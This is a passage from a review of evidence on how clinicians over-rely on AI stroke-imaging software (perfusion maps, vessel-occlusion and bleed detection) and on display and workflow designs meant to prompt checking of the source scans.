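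Newer evidence confirms that the software misses more occlusions in smaller arteries. *AI Stroke Tools Miss Half of Distal Occlusions* (Yesil, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 31 reports covering 15,708 patients. Pooled sensitivity was 91.6% for the carotid and the main trunk but only 52.7% for branches of the middle cerebral artery, although the evidence on branches was of very low certainty. Pooled figures for "large vessel occlusion" in general, such as the 87% in *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, depend on which arteries each study included, so they can obscure this difference.

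In Yesil's example, a doctor examines a patient and estimates a 30% chance of a blocked branch. If the software then sends no alert, the chance falls only to 17.6%, which is still far too high to send the patient home. For a blockage in the carotid or the main trunk, the same calculation with the pooled figures gives about 4%. Yesil advises radiologists to treat a missing alert as uninformative. This slightly overstates the case, because even for branches a missing alert roughly halves the odds of a blockage.

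Some newer products also search for blockages in medium-sized vessels. *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) tested Aidoc's version on 3,031 emergency angiograms from a region with ten hospitals. The software found 76.1% of the medium-vessel blockages, and radiologists identified 79.2% in their reports. For large vessels, the software found 92.8% and radiologists identified 87.0%. Both differences could be due to chance, so on this evidence the software was about as good as routine reporting.

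The software and the radiologists missed blockages in different patients. The software identified 42 patients whose blockages were missing from the radiologists' reports, and missed 40 of the 218 blockages it was designed to find. The method partly explains this difference, because experts reread only the scans that the software or the radiologist had marked as positive or doubtful, and so did not look for blockages that both had missed. Still, a hospital benefits from both only if its radiologists keep searching the scans that the software has not flagged.

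Doctors might stop looking at scans the software hasn't flagged because so few of them show a blockage. Andersson and colleagues' figures imply that about 2,615 scans had no alert and that only 40 of these, or 1.5%, had a known blockage within the software's range. A doctor who stopped looking at unflagged scans would be right in about 98 cases out of 100 and might not hear about the missed blockages for months. Unflagged scans would be much more likely to show a blockage in patients with sudden paralysis or loss of speech.

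The software can also fail to produce any result, as it did in 79 of 704 cases at the first hospital in Kunst's study, 20 of 642 at the second, and 7.5% of scans in Andersson's study. Unless the software reports the failure clearly, the stroke team sees nothing on their phones, just as they would after a normal scan.

All these studies measure how often over-reliance on an alert could harm a patient. To find out how often it does, researchers would need to compare how many unflagged blockages doctors miss with and without the software.

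### Assisted reading of angiograms and plain CT

Reader studies can compare how the same doctors read the same scans with and without the software. The two main studies of Brainomix's software used this design, but neither reported the cases that the software got wrong.

In *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, 21 British clinicians read 20 angiograms, half of which showed a large vessel occlusion. Twelve of them read each scan twice, once with the software's markings and once without, at least two weeks apart. The other nine completed only the first session. With the software, sensitivity rose from 82% to 94% and specificity from 75% to 91%. The clinicians were also more confident and about 10 seconds faster per case.

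Part of this improvement came from how the researchers scored uncertainty. Clinicians could answer "I need a second opinion", which the researchers counted as a mistake in the main analysis. Clinicians gave this answer 42 times without the software and 18 times with it. When the researchers excluded those answers, sensitivity still rose, from 88% to 98%, but the increase in specificity was no longer statistically significant.

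Fewer requests for help are a good thing only if the software is right. A clinician who correctly stops worrying about a normal scan saves a colleague's time. But asking for a second opinion is one of the main ways to catch an error, and a clinician reassured by a wrong marking is less likely to ask. The study reports the total number of requests, but not how many requests clinicians dropped when the software was wrong.

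Excluding requests for a second opinion, the clinicians missed three blockages with the software and reported six that did not exist. Without it, they missed 20 and reported 13 that did not exist. Over-reliance could account for some of the nine remaining errors, but only if the software had made the same mistakes. Individual changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 44. The clinician who lost 10 points may have followed wrong output or read a few difficult scans worse the second time. With 20 scans, changing two answers is enough to produce a loss of that size.

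The study also avoided the software's known weaknesses. The researchers chose scans of adequate quality and included only blockages in the carotid or the first part of the middle cerebral artery, which the software is designed to find. They told the clinicians that any blockage would be at the front of the brain, information that a doctor on duty doesn't get.

The other study concerned ASPECTS, the ten-region score of early damage on plain CT. In *Impact of e-ASPECTS software on the performance of physicians*, Kobeissi, Kallmes and colleagues (2023) had ten American neurologists and neuroradiologists score 54 scans with and without the software. Three neuroradiologists who could see follow-up scans set the correct scores. With the software, the main measure of accuracy, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.81 to 0.83. Agreement with the three neuroradiologists on each patient's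 total score improved more clearly, from 0.70 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

The software helped the weakest readers most, and the differences in accuracy between readers narrowed. This is welcome if weaker readers noticed damage they would otherwise have overlooked. But the differences could also narrow if readers copied the software, and then a wrong score would mislead all of them in the same direction. When a hospital asks two doctors to score a scan separately, the second opinion adds less if both have already seen the software's score.

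The existing data could distinguish these explanations. Ten readers scored ten regions on each of 54 scans with and without the software, which gives about 5,400 pairs of judgements. The researchers could use these pairs to estimate a harmful switch rate, which is how often a reader was right without the software but wrong with it.

Brainomix funded the ASPECTS study, and four of its authors were company employees. Three authors of the angiogram study had affiliations with the company, and one of them wrote the patient descriptions that accompanied the scans. People with a stake in the product therefore helped decide which scans to include and which results to report, and the reported results did not include an analysis of the software's errors. These ties do not make the results false, and companies often pay for studies that nobody else would fund.

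### Bleeding detection on plain CT

Hospitals use similar software to look for bleeding in the head. Its mistakes matter in stroke because a bleed rules out the clot-dissolving drug. The evidence on this software is better than for perfusion maps because several studies observed radiologists in their daily work.

Savage, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, followed radiologists at one centre as they read 9,954 head scans over two periods, the first without Aidoc's software and the second with it. Sensitivity was nearly the same, at 98.6% without the software and 98.9% with it. Specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%, a small but statistically significant change that implies roughly 25 extra false reports of bleeding among the 4,870 scans without a bleed in the second period. The average time to finish a report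 on a bleed did not improve.

Radiologists may have accepted false alerts, which could explain the fall in specificity, but the two periods involved different patients and were several months apart, so there may be other causes. The checking method could also have hidden some over-reliance. A panel reviewed every scan on which the radiologist and the software disagreed but only some of those on which they agreed, so it may have missed cases where a radiologist followed a wrong alert.

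Aidoc's Jerome Avondo objected to the study's conclusions in the Radiology Business article *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. He argued that the software is mainly a safety net for rare cases, that results from one hospital may not apply elsewhere, and that the company had updated the program since the scans in 2021. The first point is fair, because radiologists who already detect 98.6% of bleeds have little room to improve. But a safety net may tempt people to be less careful, so its effect on unflagged scans matters.

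Reading times offer some reassurance about over-reliance. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) compared them in a large network whose radiologists read scans remotely. When the radiologist found no bleed, scans that the software had falsely flagged took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read, compared with 8 minutes 38 seconds for scans it had not flagged. The extra minute suggests that the radiologists examined the suspicious area and did not simply accept the flag. Over 4,464 false flags, it adds up to about 77 hours of radiologists' time.

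This comparison includes only false flags that the radiologists rejected. If a radiologist accepted a false flag and reported a bleed, the scan went into a different group. Falsely flagged scans may also take longer to read for other reasons, such as calcium deposits or artefacts that are hard for both people and software to interpret.

Reading times for unflagged scans are more informative about omission errors. After the software arrived, radiologists spent an average of 13 seconds longer on these scans than the 8 minutes 25 seconds they had previously averaged on normal scans. The average should have fallen if they had begun to skim. They also reported 384 bleeds that the software had missed, about a quarter of all the bleeds they found. So they were still reading the unflagged scans, although reading time is an imperfect measure of attention and nobody knows how many bleeds both they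 and the software missed.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of radiologists in a national teleradiology practice, in which 4 of 65 (6.2%) agreed that they tended to scrutinise a scan less thoroughly if the software had labelled it negative. None of the four was a neuroradiologist. With so few respondents, the true share could be from about 2% to 15%.

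The real number is probably higher than the survey figure, because people are poor judges of their own attention and few professionals like to admit to carelessness, even anonymously. The figure also leaves out anyone who chose "neutral". But these radiologists had good reason to be suspicious of the software, since only 12 of the 65 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. In the study of reading times, only about one flag in five was correct.

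That experience may not carry over to software with fewer false alarms. In the study by Andersson and colleagues, the vessel software sent 11 false alerts and 178 correct ones, so its users would have less reason to be suspicious. Accuracy also varies between products that detect bleeding. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found sensitivities from 68.2% to 99.7% across published studies, so it would be dangerous to use the worst of these products with habits that are reasonable for the best.

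One study reports what radiologists decided when the software was wrong in routine use. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists’ workflow*, examined 415 head scans that two general radiologists read with a Korean product at a hospital in Seoul. The radiologists did not know anyone was studying them. The software missed two bleeds and raised four false alarms, and the radiologists were right in all six cases.

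The other studies lack this kind of result, but six cases are very few. Even if radiologists followed wrong output 39% of the time, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no errors in six cases. The result rules out the possibility that radiologists nearly always follow the software when it is wrong, but they could still follow it often enough to be a serious problem.

Kim, Jang and colleagues also show that the software can matter even when radiologists read every scan properly. Radiologists decided what to read first using the probability of bleeding that the software displayed beside each scan in the queue. The typical scan with a bleed moved from about seventh place in the day's reading order to between first and second. Triage software is meant to do this, but a bleed with a low score would presumably move down the queue, and the radiologist might then diagnose it correctly but too late.

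### How often clinicians open the source data

Studies of radiologists reading scans cannot show how often a neurologist at home acts on the summary alone. To find out, researchers would need to record which images the neurologist opened before deciding. CULVO recorded only the physicians' scores and recommendations, and the Brainomix study of angiograms timed each case as a whole.

Aziz, Sriwastwa and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Vessel Occlusion Software in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, note a "surprising lack of information" about how the software works, who uses it and how it performs in unbiased real-world tests. They attribute this to the software being proprietary.

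Ebirim, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow improvements from automated large vessel occlusion detection algorithms*, counted how many staff at four thrombectomy centres used a vessel-detection platform each week and how many comments they posted per patient. Among 101 patients who had a thrombectomy, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 2.6 minutes shorter for each additional comment per patient. The number of users made no clear difference.

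Ebirim and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of engagement, and teams who discuss a patient in the app could plausibly work faster. However, frequent discussion may also be a sign of a well-organised hospital that would have been fast anyway. The number of comments is also a poor measure of whether clinicians check the software's output, because a neurologist who writes "small core, good mismatch, please transfer" adds to the count whether or not they have looked at the scan.

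## How the display affects how closely clinicians look

The designers of stroke software choose what a doctor sees first, what takes an extra click to reach and which parts of the brain stay uncoloured. These choices may affect whether the doctor checks the summary. Most of the relevant experiments come from breast and chest imaging, and they suggest that a display can change where readers look and what they decide.

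### What is on the page

A summary page from Rapid shows the pink core and the green delayed region on grey brain slices, alongside the volume of each, the mismatch volume and the mismatch ratio. In an example from *The Pathophysiology of Collateral Circulation in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, the core is 15 mL, the delayed region is 160 mL, the mismatch volume is 145 mL and the ratio is 10.6. The numbers are shown without a margin of error, and the contrast curves and the motion graph are on separate pages. The stroke team may first see the summary as a picture a few centimetres wide on a phone.

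An automated summary could discourage checking in four ways. The first number a doctor reads may influence their later judgements. Exact numbers may seem more certain than they are. The colours may draw attention away from the rest of the brain. Opening the source data also takes effort, particularly on a phone.

### Anchoring on the first figure

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number or opinion to pull later judgements towards it. A neurologist who reads "core 15 mL" on a phone before opening the plain CT may expect the scan to show very little damage. Morelli and colleagues recommend starting with the quality of the data rather than isolated volumes, but the volumes are the easiest thing on the page to read.

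The mammography experiment with secretly altered suggestions, which Filippo Pesapane led in Milan, comes closest to testing whether it matters if clinicians see the AI's output before or after they decide. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the radiologists sometimes saw the AI's category before making a decision and sometimes afterwards. They followed a wrong category in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first, and changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it after deciding.

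Looking at the mammogram first therefore gave little protection. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 65 include mistakes the radiologists would have made without any AI. The researchers also use "anchoring" for the second situation, in which the radiologist formed an opinion first. Their anchoring rate therefore does not measure how much seeing a number first influences a radiologist's judgment.

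These radiologists were choosing between categories they use every day. Stroke doctors, who seldom have their own core estimate, may be more influenced by the software's figure, but this experiment cannot show whether they are.

### False precision

The ratio of 10.6 in the example is more precise than the volumes beside it justify. A core displayed as 15 mL could be from 14.5 to 15.5 mL, and if the delayed region is rounded similarly, the ratio could be from 10.3 to 11.1. The measurement error is much larger than the rounding error. If the true core were 10 mL, the ratio would be 16, and if it were 20 mL, 8.

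The error would be harmless in this patient because any ratio in that range is far above the trial limit of 1.8. But near a limit, a difference of a few millilitres can change whether a patient qualifies, as in the earlier DEFUSE 3 examples.

The solid colours also look more definite than the measurements behind them. A voxel with 29% of normal blood flow is pink and one with 31% is not, although the scan can't reliably measure so small a difference. The 61-year-old woman whose core disappeared at a stricter threshold had 182 mL of tissue delayed by more than 4 seconds, 125 mL by more than 6 and 56 mL by more than 10. The summary map shows only the 125 mL, with a sharp edge. Buoso and colleagues warn that automated maps give an "impression of objective accuracy" even though they depend on the choice of thresholds.

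That warning is expert opinion, and none of the work discussed here tested whether showing a margin of error would change what doctors do. A doctor who saw "68 mL, probably between 45 and 90" might open the source data. But if every page had a range that wide, doctors might soon stop noticing it.

### Attention drawn away from unmarked areas

Most of the brain on a summary page is uncoloured, and a doctor may assume that those parts are healthy. Capasso, Vallone and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative versus automatic evaluation of CT perfusion parameters*, measured how much a doctor could miss by assuming this. Two neuroradiologists in Modena reviewed scans from 50 patients with a suspected stroke at the back of the brain, 44 of whom had one. They compared Rapid's pink and green summary map with the full colour maps from the same scans.

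| Strokes visible, out of 44 | Full colour map | Summary map |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed arrival of contrast (Tmax) | 40 | 29 (green) |
| Low blood flow | 27 | 3 (pink) |

The summary map showed no delay in 11 of the stroke patients, and in four others it apparently coloured the wrong territory. Most of the 11 had small deep infarcts, but three had larger ones in the occipital lobe or cerebellum. In ten patients the neuroradiologists could see the infarct on the plain CT, although Rapid had marked no core there.

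A missing pink area was not always an error, because some of the tissue may still have been alive. The study can't show whether the full maps cause more false alarms, because it included only six patients without a stroke, and the researchers chose them partly because their maps looked normal. It also doesn't show that the display made anyone careless, since the neuroradiologists looked at every map. It does show how much doctors can miss if they look only at the summary for a part of the brain where the software performs poorly.

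*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how marks change behaviour. The researchers tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with marks from a commercial program, Lunit. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed and 14 mammograms on which it raised a false alarm. They published the full study in *Radiology* in July 2026.

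The readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the program had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, equivalent to a drop from 10 of the 14 cancers to five or six. The readers also paused their gaze slightly less often on these mammograms, at 0.44 times per second compared with 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues' explanation that readers searched less when the program had not highlighted the right area.

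The change in gaze was very small, however: less than one fixation over 25 seconds, a typical reading time for a mammogram without marks. The rate also covers the whole mammogram, so it does not show that readers looked less at the cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the program had not marked it.

The readers did better with AI even on the mammograms where it raised false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. One reason may be that the program gave each mark a score out of 100, and low scores reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

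The readers could also have become less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round, which always had the AI. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, so it may account for part of both changes. An earlier experiment by Alberdi and colleagues avoided this problem by giving separate groups of readers the same mammograms with and without older detection software. On cancers that the software had missed, readers were right 46% of the time without it and 21% with it (reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). The two experiments have different weaknesses but similar results, so a missing mark probably does real harm.

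Clinicians sometimes read images more accurately while looking at less of them. Another eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tested 12 radiologists on 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, as HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* reports, and they spent longer on the cancers. Their overall accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and their reading times did not clearly change. Marks that are usually right direct attention to where it is most useful, but they become dangerous when the abnormality is somewhere else.

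Focusing on one task can make clinicians overlook other things even without software. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a typical nodule, to the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists didn't notice it. The article suggests that AI could reduce such errors by highlighting every abnormality in an image. Perfusion software can't do this, because it leaves tumours and bleeds uncoloured.

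### The effort of opening the source data

An FDA filing that Innolitics reprints lists poor contrast arrival and excessive movement among the reasons not to use Rapid's perfusion results to select patients for thrombectomy. Checking the separate graphs for these problems is therefore part of using the product as the FDA cleared it.

Phones make checking harder. Large numbers and solid colours are legible on a small screen, but the faint grey signs of early infarction may not be, and the app may compress the images. Some summaries are also just pictures. According to another filing on Innolitics, CT Perfusion V1.0 can export its coloured result as an ordinary image file. A doctor who receives only that file can't scroll through the slices or open a contrast curve.

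The best evidence that effort matters is the randomised annotation experiment described earlier, in which participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Checking marks also seems to take time even when the image is already open. In the mammography study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, though mammograms with many marks may also be harder to read.

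None of these experiments varied the number of steps it takes to get from a stroke summary to its source data. The effect could be large, because a doctor at home may have to find a laptop and log in to the hospital's system while a colleague waits on the phone.

### Boxes, records and explanations

Three experiments tested whether displaying AI output differently can make its errors less harmful. Bernstein and colleagues asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four rounds, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a CT scan. In the last three rounds, the radiologists saw the label "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly from an AI program. In fact, the researchers had chosen the labels and made 12 of them wrong. They excluded one radiologist who doubted the cover story.

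| Presentation | Cancers missed when wrongly labelled normal | False alarms when wrongly labelled abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label, saved in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label, not saved | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label and box, saved | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists missed significantly fewer cancers when the program also drew boxes, which it did only on X-rays it labelled abnormal. The missed cancers were on X-rays without boxes, so this result doesn't show that a box helps a reader check the output. Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes saved effort on the X-rays that had them and left the radiologists with more attention for the others.

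The evidence for this explanation is weak. Four cancers had a wrong "Normal" label, so the five radiologists made only 20 readings of them in each round, and the improvement amounts to two or three readings. The round with boxes also always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same X-rays three times.

The effect of record-keeping was also small. When the radiologists believed the label would not stay in the patient's file, they raised significantly fewer false alarms, a difference of about two readings out of 40. They also missed fewer cancers, but that difference could be due to chance. The order of these two rounds varied between radiologists, so practice is a less likely explanation here than for the boxes.

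Bernstein and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to contradict a program when the disagreement is recorded. In Modena, Rapid automatically sent its results to the hospital's image archive, so a doctor who recommended thrombectomy despite a reported core of 110 mL would leave a record of disagreeing with it. The radiologists in the experiment faced no legal risk, so the effect could be larger in practice.

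Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested AI explanations in a much larger experiment. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Each participant saw some predictions from a reasonable model and some from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants also saw a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction.

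Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The reasonable model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. This difference of about 2 points could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heat maps therefore did not prevent the biased model from lowering accuracy, but a moderate benefit is still possible.

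Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an obviously biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Clinicians can recognize a highlighted bone as a warning only if they know that it should not affect the diagnosis.

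Heat maps seemed to work much better in Pesapane's experiment. When radiologists saw the wrong category first, they followed it in 17.8% of readings with heat maps and 36.1% without them. After statistical adjustment the reduction was smaller, with an odds ratio of 0.56, equivalent to a fall from 36% to about 24%. The experiment included only six radiologists, and they always used the heat maps in the last round, so practice may explain some of the benefit.

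Jabbour's experiment is stronger because it was larger and assigned the heat maps at random. Both results could still be right, because breast radiologists can judge whether a highlighted area looks like cancer, while hospital doctors may have little idea what a heat map over a rib means.

Stroke summaries raise the same issue because the coloured map partly explains the core volume. A neuroradiologist will notice pink in a fluid-filled ventricle immediately, but an emergency physician who rarely sees these maps may not.

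### Whether polish lowers scrutiny

It seems plausible that doctors are less critical of a neat, colourful page than of a rough one. To test this, researchers would have to show doctors the same incorrect volumes and maps in polished and plain layouts, with equal access to the source data, and record what the doctors opened and decided.

None of the experiments described here isolated the effect of how finished a display looks. Taib, Bernstein, Jabbour and Pesapane changed what readers were told or shown, such as a mark, a box or a heat map, but not how finished it looked. Capasso and colleagues compared two displays of the same perfusion data, but the full colour maps contain more information than the summary map, so the comparison can't show whether polish matters. Sánchez discusses the similar worry that fluent, confident text from AI makes automation bias more likely, but notes that the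 reviewed studies had not tested this directly.

A well-designed page could in some cases make a doctor look more closely than a plain text message would. If the page shows where an 85 mL core is, the doctor may notice that it crosses two territories or overlaps an old scar, which a message reading "core 85 mL" would not reveal. Hospitals have more reason to worry about what the page leaves out and how hard it is to reach the source data than about how the page looks.

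### The case for a standard display

Doctors disagree a great deal when they read early strokes by eye, but less when they use a standard display. In *Observer Agreement on Computed Tomography Perfusion Imaging in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, El-Tawil, Mair and colleagues (2019) asked 57 volunteers from ten countries to read scans from 24 patients. One researcher had processed all the scans with MIStar, so everyone saw identical maps. The readers agreed more closely about the extent of a stroke when they used the delay maps or a two-colour map of core and penumbra than when they used the plain CT or the maps of blood flow and blood volume.

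Neuroradiologists agreed most, but the pattern was the same across specialties and levels of experience. This strongly supports using automated maps in a small hospital at night, where the alternative may be one doctor's uncertain reading of a plain CT. Similarly, the automated ASPECTS software described earlier helped the weakest readers most. Capasso and colleagues also acknowledge earlier reports that judging mismatch by eye is unreliable.

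Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, however. If a patient moves during the scan, 57 doctors can all agree on a false core. El-Tawil and colleagues measured only agreement, and their readers had every map and no time pressure, unlike a neurologist looking at one picture on a phone.

Readers agreed well on both the two-colour map and the full delay maps, and in Modena the full delay map revealed 11 more strokes than the green area did. Showing everyone the same full delay map could therefore provide much of the consistency of a standard display while hiding fewer strokes.

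## Workflow and software designs that make clinicians look at the source

A clearer display helps only if someone looks at it. Hospitals and software companies can also build a check of the source images into the stroke call, so that it does not depend on a tired doctor remembering to do it. At least seven designs could do this, and parts of several already exist in stroke products. But researchers have tested the underlying ideas mostly on X-rays, heart sounds and photographs of meals, and no experiment appears to have tested any of them on stroke doctors using faulty perfusion summaries.

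### A first reading before the summary appears

The plain CT and the angiogram are usually ready before the perfusion volumes, which take up to three minutes to process, according to RapidAI's *Frequently Asked Questions*. During that wait, an app could show the neurologist both scans and have them record whether there is a bleed, which artery is blocked, and whether they would recommend thrombectomy on this evidence. It would show the volumes only after they answered. This adds almost no time if the neurologist is already at the screen, and perhaps a minute if they open the app after the volumes are ready.

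Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two reading orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's output together with each X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could then revise them. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output immediately reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Those who answered first took a median of 139 seconds per X-ray, compared with 152 seconds for the others, although individual times varied widely.

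The benefit was small. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, participants who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they did worse, at 94% compared with 96%. Both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time.

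Answering first seems to have worked by making the radiologists reluctant to change their answers. They revised only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI, although the AI alone was more accurate than they were. Stroke doctors who did the same would reject many correct volumes along with the incorrect ones.

In a newer experiment, participants gave up their first answers too easily. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told them the AI was 96% accurate, then secretly reduced its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 0% in the last ten. Half the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer.

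In the last ten recordings, the participants who classified first gave the correct final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. That gap could be due to chance, but classifying first showed no sign of the expected benefit. The unaided first answers had not become less accurate during the experiment, so the participants who classified first were abandoning correct answers to follow a system that was always wrong. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI.

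The difference in expertise may explain why the two experiments disagree. Fogliato's radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, while 18 of Schlicker's 48 participants were still students. An emergency physician who rarely sees perfusion maps may behave more like the students.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), Pesapane calls reading the images before seeing the AI's output the cheapest protection against anchoring. His own mammography experiment gives this little support. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions in 41.7% of cases when shown them before deciding and 38.3% when shown them afterward. For the most experienced, the rates were 30.0% and 28.3%.

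A better reason to record a doctor's first reading is that it lets a hospital detect and count harmful switches, in which the doctor abandons a correct reading for a wrong one after seeing the software's output. The record is only reliable if the doctor has not already seen the software's volumes. RapidAI sends its results to the image archive, email and the phone app at the same time, so a hospital that delayed them in the app would also have to delay them in the archive and email.

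### Withholding the volumes when the scan fails

Before releasing any number, the software could check the motion graph and the contrast curves. If the patient had moved too much, the phone would display "No volumes: head movement" and links to the graph and the full maps, instead of a core of 0 mL. For a milder fault, the volumes could appear under a banner naming the problem.

Current products have some features that prompt clinicians to check the source images. Philips' user manual *Brain Perfusion* (2021) describes coloured "traffic lights" that indicate scan quality. If the scanner took images more than four seconds apart, the software's maps and numbers show only relative values, not quantitative measurements. Philips also tells users not to base a diagnosis on the results if the contrast curves are incomplete. However, the company's quick-start guide, *CT Brain Perfusion*, lists as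 a benefit the automatic sending of summary maps to the archive, which may give a doctor a finished-looking map from a doubtful scan.

RapidAI says its warnings generally mean a contrast problem or too much movement. According to an FDA filing posted on Innolitics, Rapid also has a trained module that detects motion artefacts on the plain CT. Companies differ on how long a scan should be. RapidAI recommends at least 65 seconds, while Philips accepts 45.

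Automatic warnings are useful because people are bad at noticing when a system starts to fail. Only 6 of the 48 participants in the heart-sound experiment reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and manufacturers are better placed to detect such failures than a doctor treating patients under time pressure.

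A doctor may mistake a missing result for a normal one, as clinicians may have done in the respiratory failure experiment described earlier. The error message should therefore name the fault and offer a next step. In Rapid, users can choose a different artery or delete images with too much movement, then reprocess the scan. Philips lets users remove up to eight time points, but no more than two in a row. If the movement lasted longer than that, the team should do without the volume estimates.

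A quality check can also miss errors unrelated to scan quality. A patient who lies still during a scan 40 minutes after onset can have a ghost core, and passing the quality check might make the doctor more confident in the incorrect core estimate.

### The scans and the volumes on one screen

A doctor is more likely to notice an error if the evidence against it is next to the number. The page could show each coloured slice beside the matching plain CT slice, with the angiogram and a small motion graph below. If the software reported a core of 0 mL but the plain CT showed an infarct, the neurologist would see both on the same page without logging in to another system.

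Rapid already produces most of the parts needed for such a design. RapidAI's *Rapid CTP* describes a view that aligns the CT with the perfusion maps, and separate plots of movement and the contrast curves. The mismatch map can also show dark areas on the CT in blue to mark tissue that may already be dead. This could reveal dead tissue that the software left out of the core because of luxury perfusion.

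Hospitals can also configure the mismatch map to show whether a patient meets the imaging criteria for thrombectomy. This is convenient, but it may discourage checking, because a doctor who already has the answer has less reason to examine the evidence beside it.

None of the experiments described here compared a combined screen with separate pages. The heart-sound experiment suggests that a combined screen may not be enough. For the last ten recordings, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. The mismatch should have alerted participants to a serious malfunction, but few reported noticing that the system had become less reliable.

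The main drawback is space, because four images on a phone may be too small to show early infarction. A phone version might show one pair of slices at a time. For vessel alerts, the FDA clearance of Rapid Vessel Occlusion describes the compressed preview images as unsuitable for diagnosis and makes the clinicians who receive them responsible for viewing the full images. Letting clinicians open the full angiogram with a single tap from the preview would make this easier.

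### A range or several thresholds instead of one volume

The page could show "core 40 mL; 0 mL at the stricter threshold" instead of "core 40 mL". Those are the figures for the 61-year-old woman described earlier, and the contrast would prompt most doctors to look at her plain CT. Doctors would spend extra time only if they decided to investigate.

RapidAI already offers several blood flow thresholds, including a 20% "golden hour" threshold that doctors often use for patients who arrive within 60 minutes of onset. The software could show the result from this threshold on the first page whenever it differs greatly from the usual result.

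A range of thresholds is not a margin of error, however. The 94-year-old man's core was 88 mL at the 30% threshold and 74 mL at 20%, but both figures come from the same contrast curves, so a fault in the curves would distort both. The comparison with later MRI in patients whose arteries had reopened suggests much wider uncertainty than this 14 mL gap. Companies that display a range should base it on comparisons of that kind.

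Adjustable thresholds also let a team pick the setting that gives the result it wants. A team that wanted to treat the 94-year-old could point out that his mismatch ratio passes at the 20% threshold. Philips warns that its default thresholds apply to only one of its two calculation methods and do not transfer to other manufacturers' software, so a hospital should agree on its settings in advance.

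There is little evidence that showing uncertainty changes behaviour. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online volunteers to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and replace it. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. One version also displayed the AI's confidence as a percentage when the AI was unsure, but volunteers who saw it did not perform significantly better than those given only the advice and an explanation. A range in millilitres may be more useful to doctors, particularly when it crosses a treatment limit, but nobody seems to have tested this.

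### An alert when the map does not match the artery

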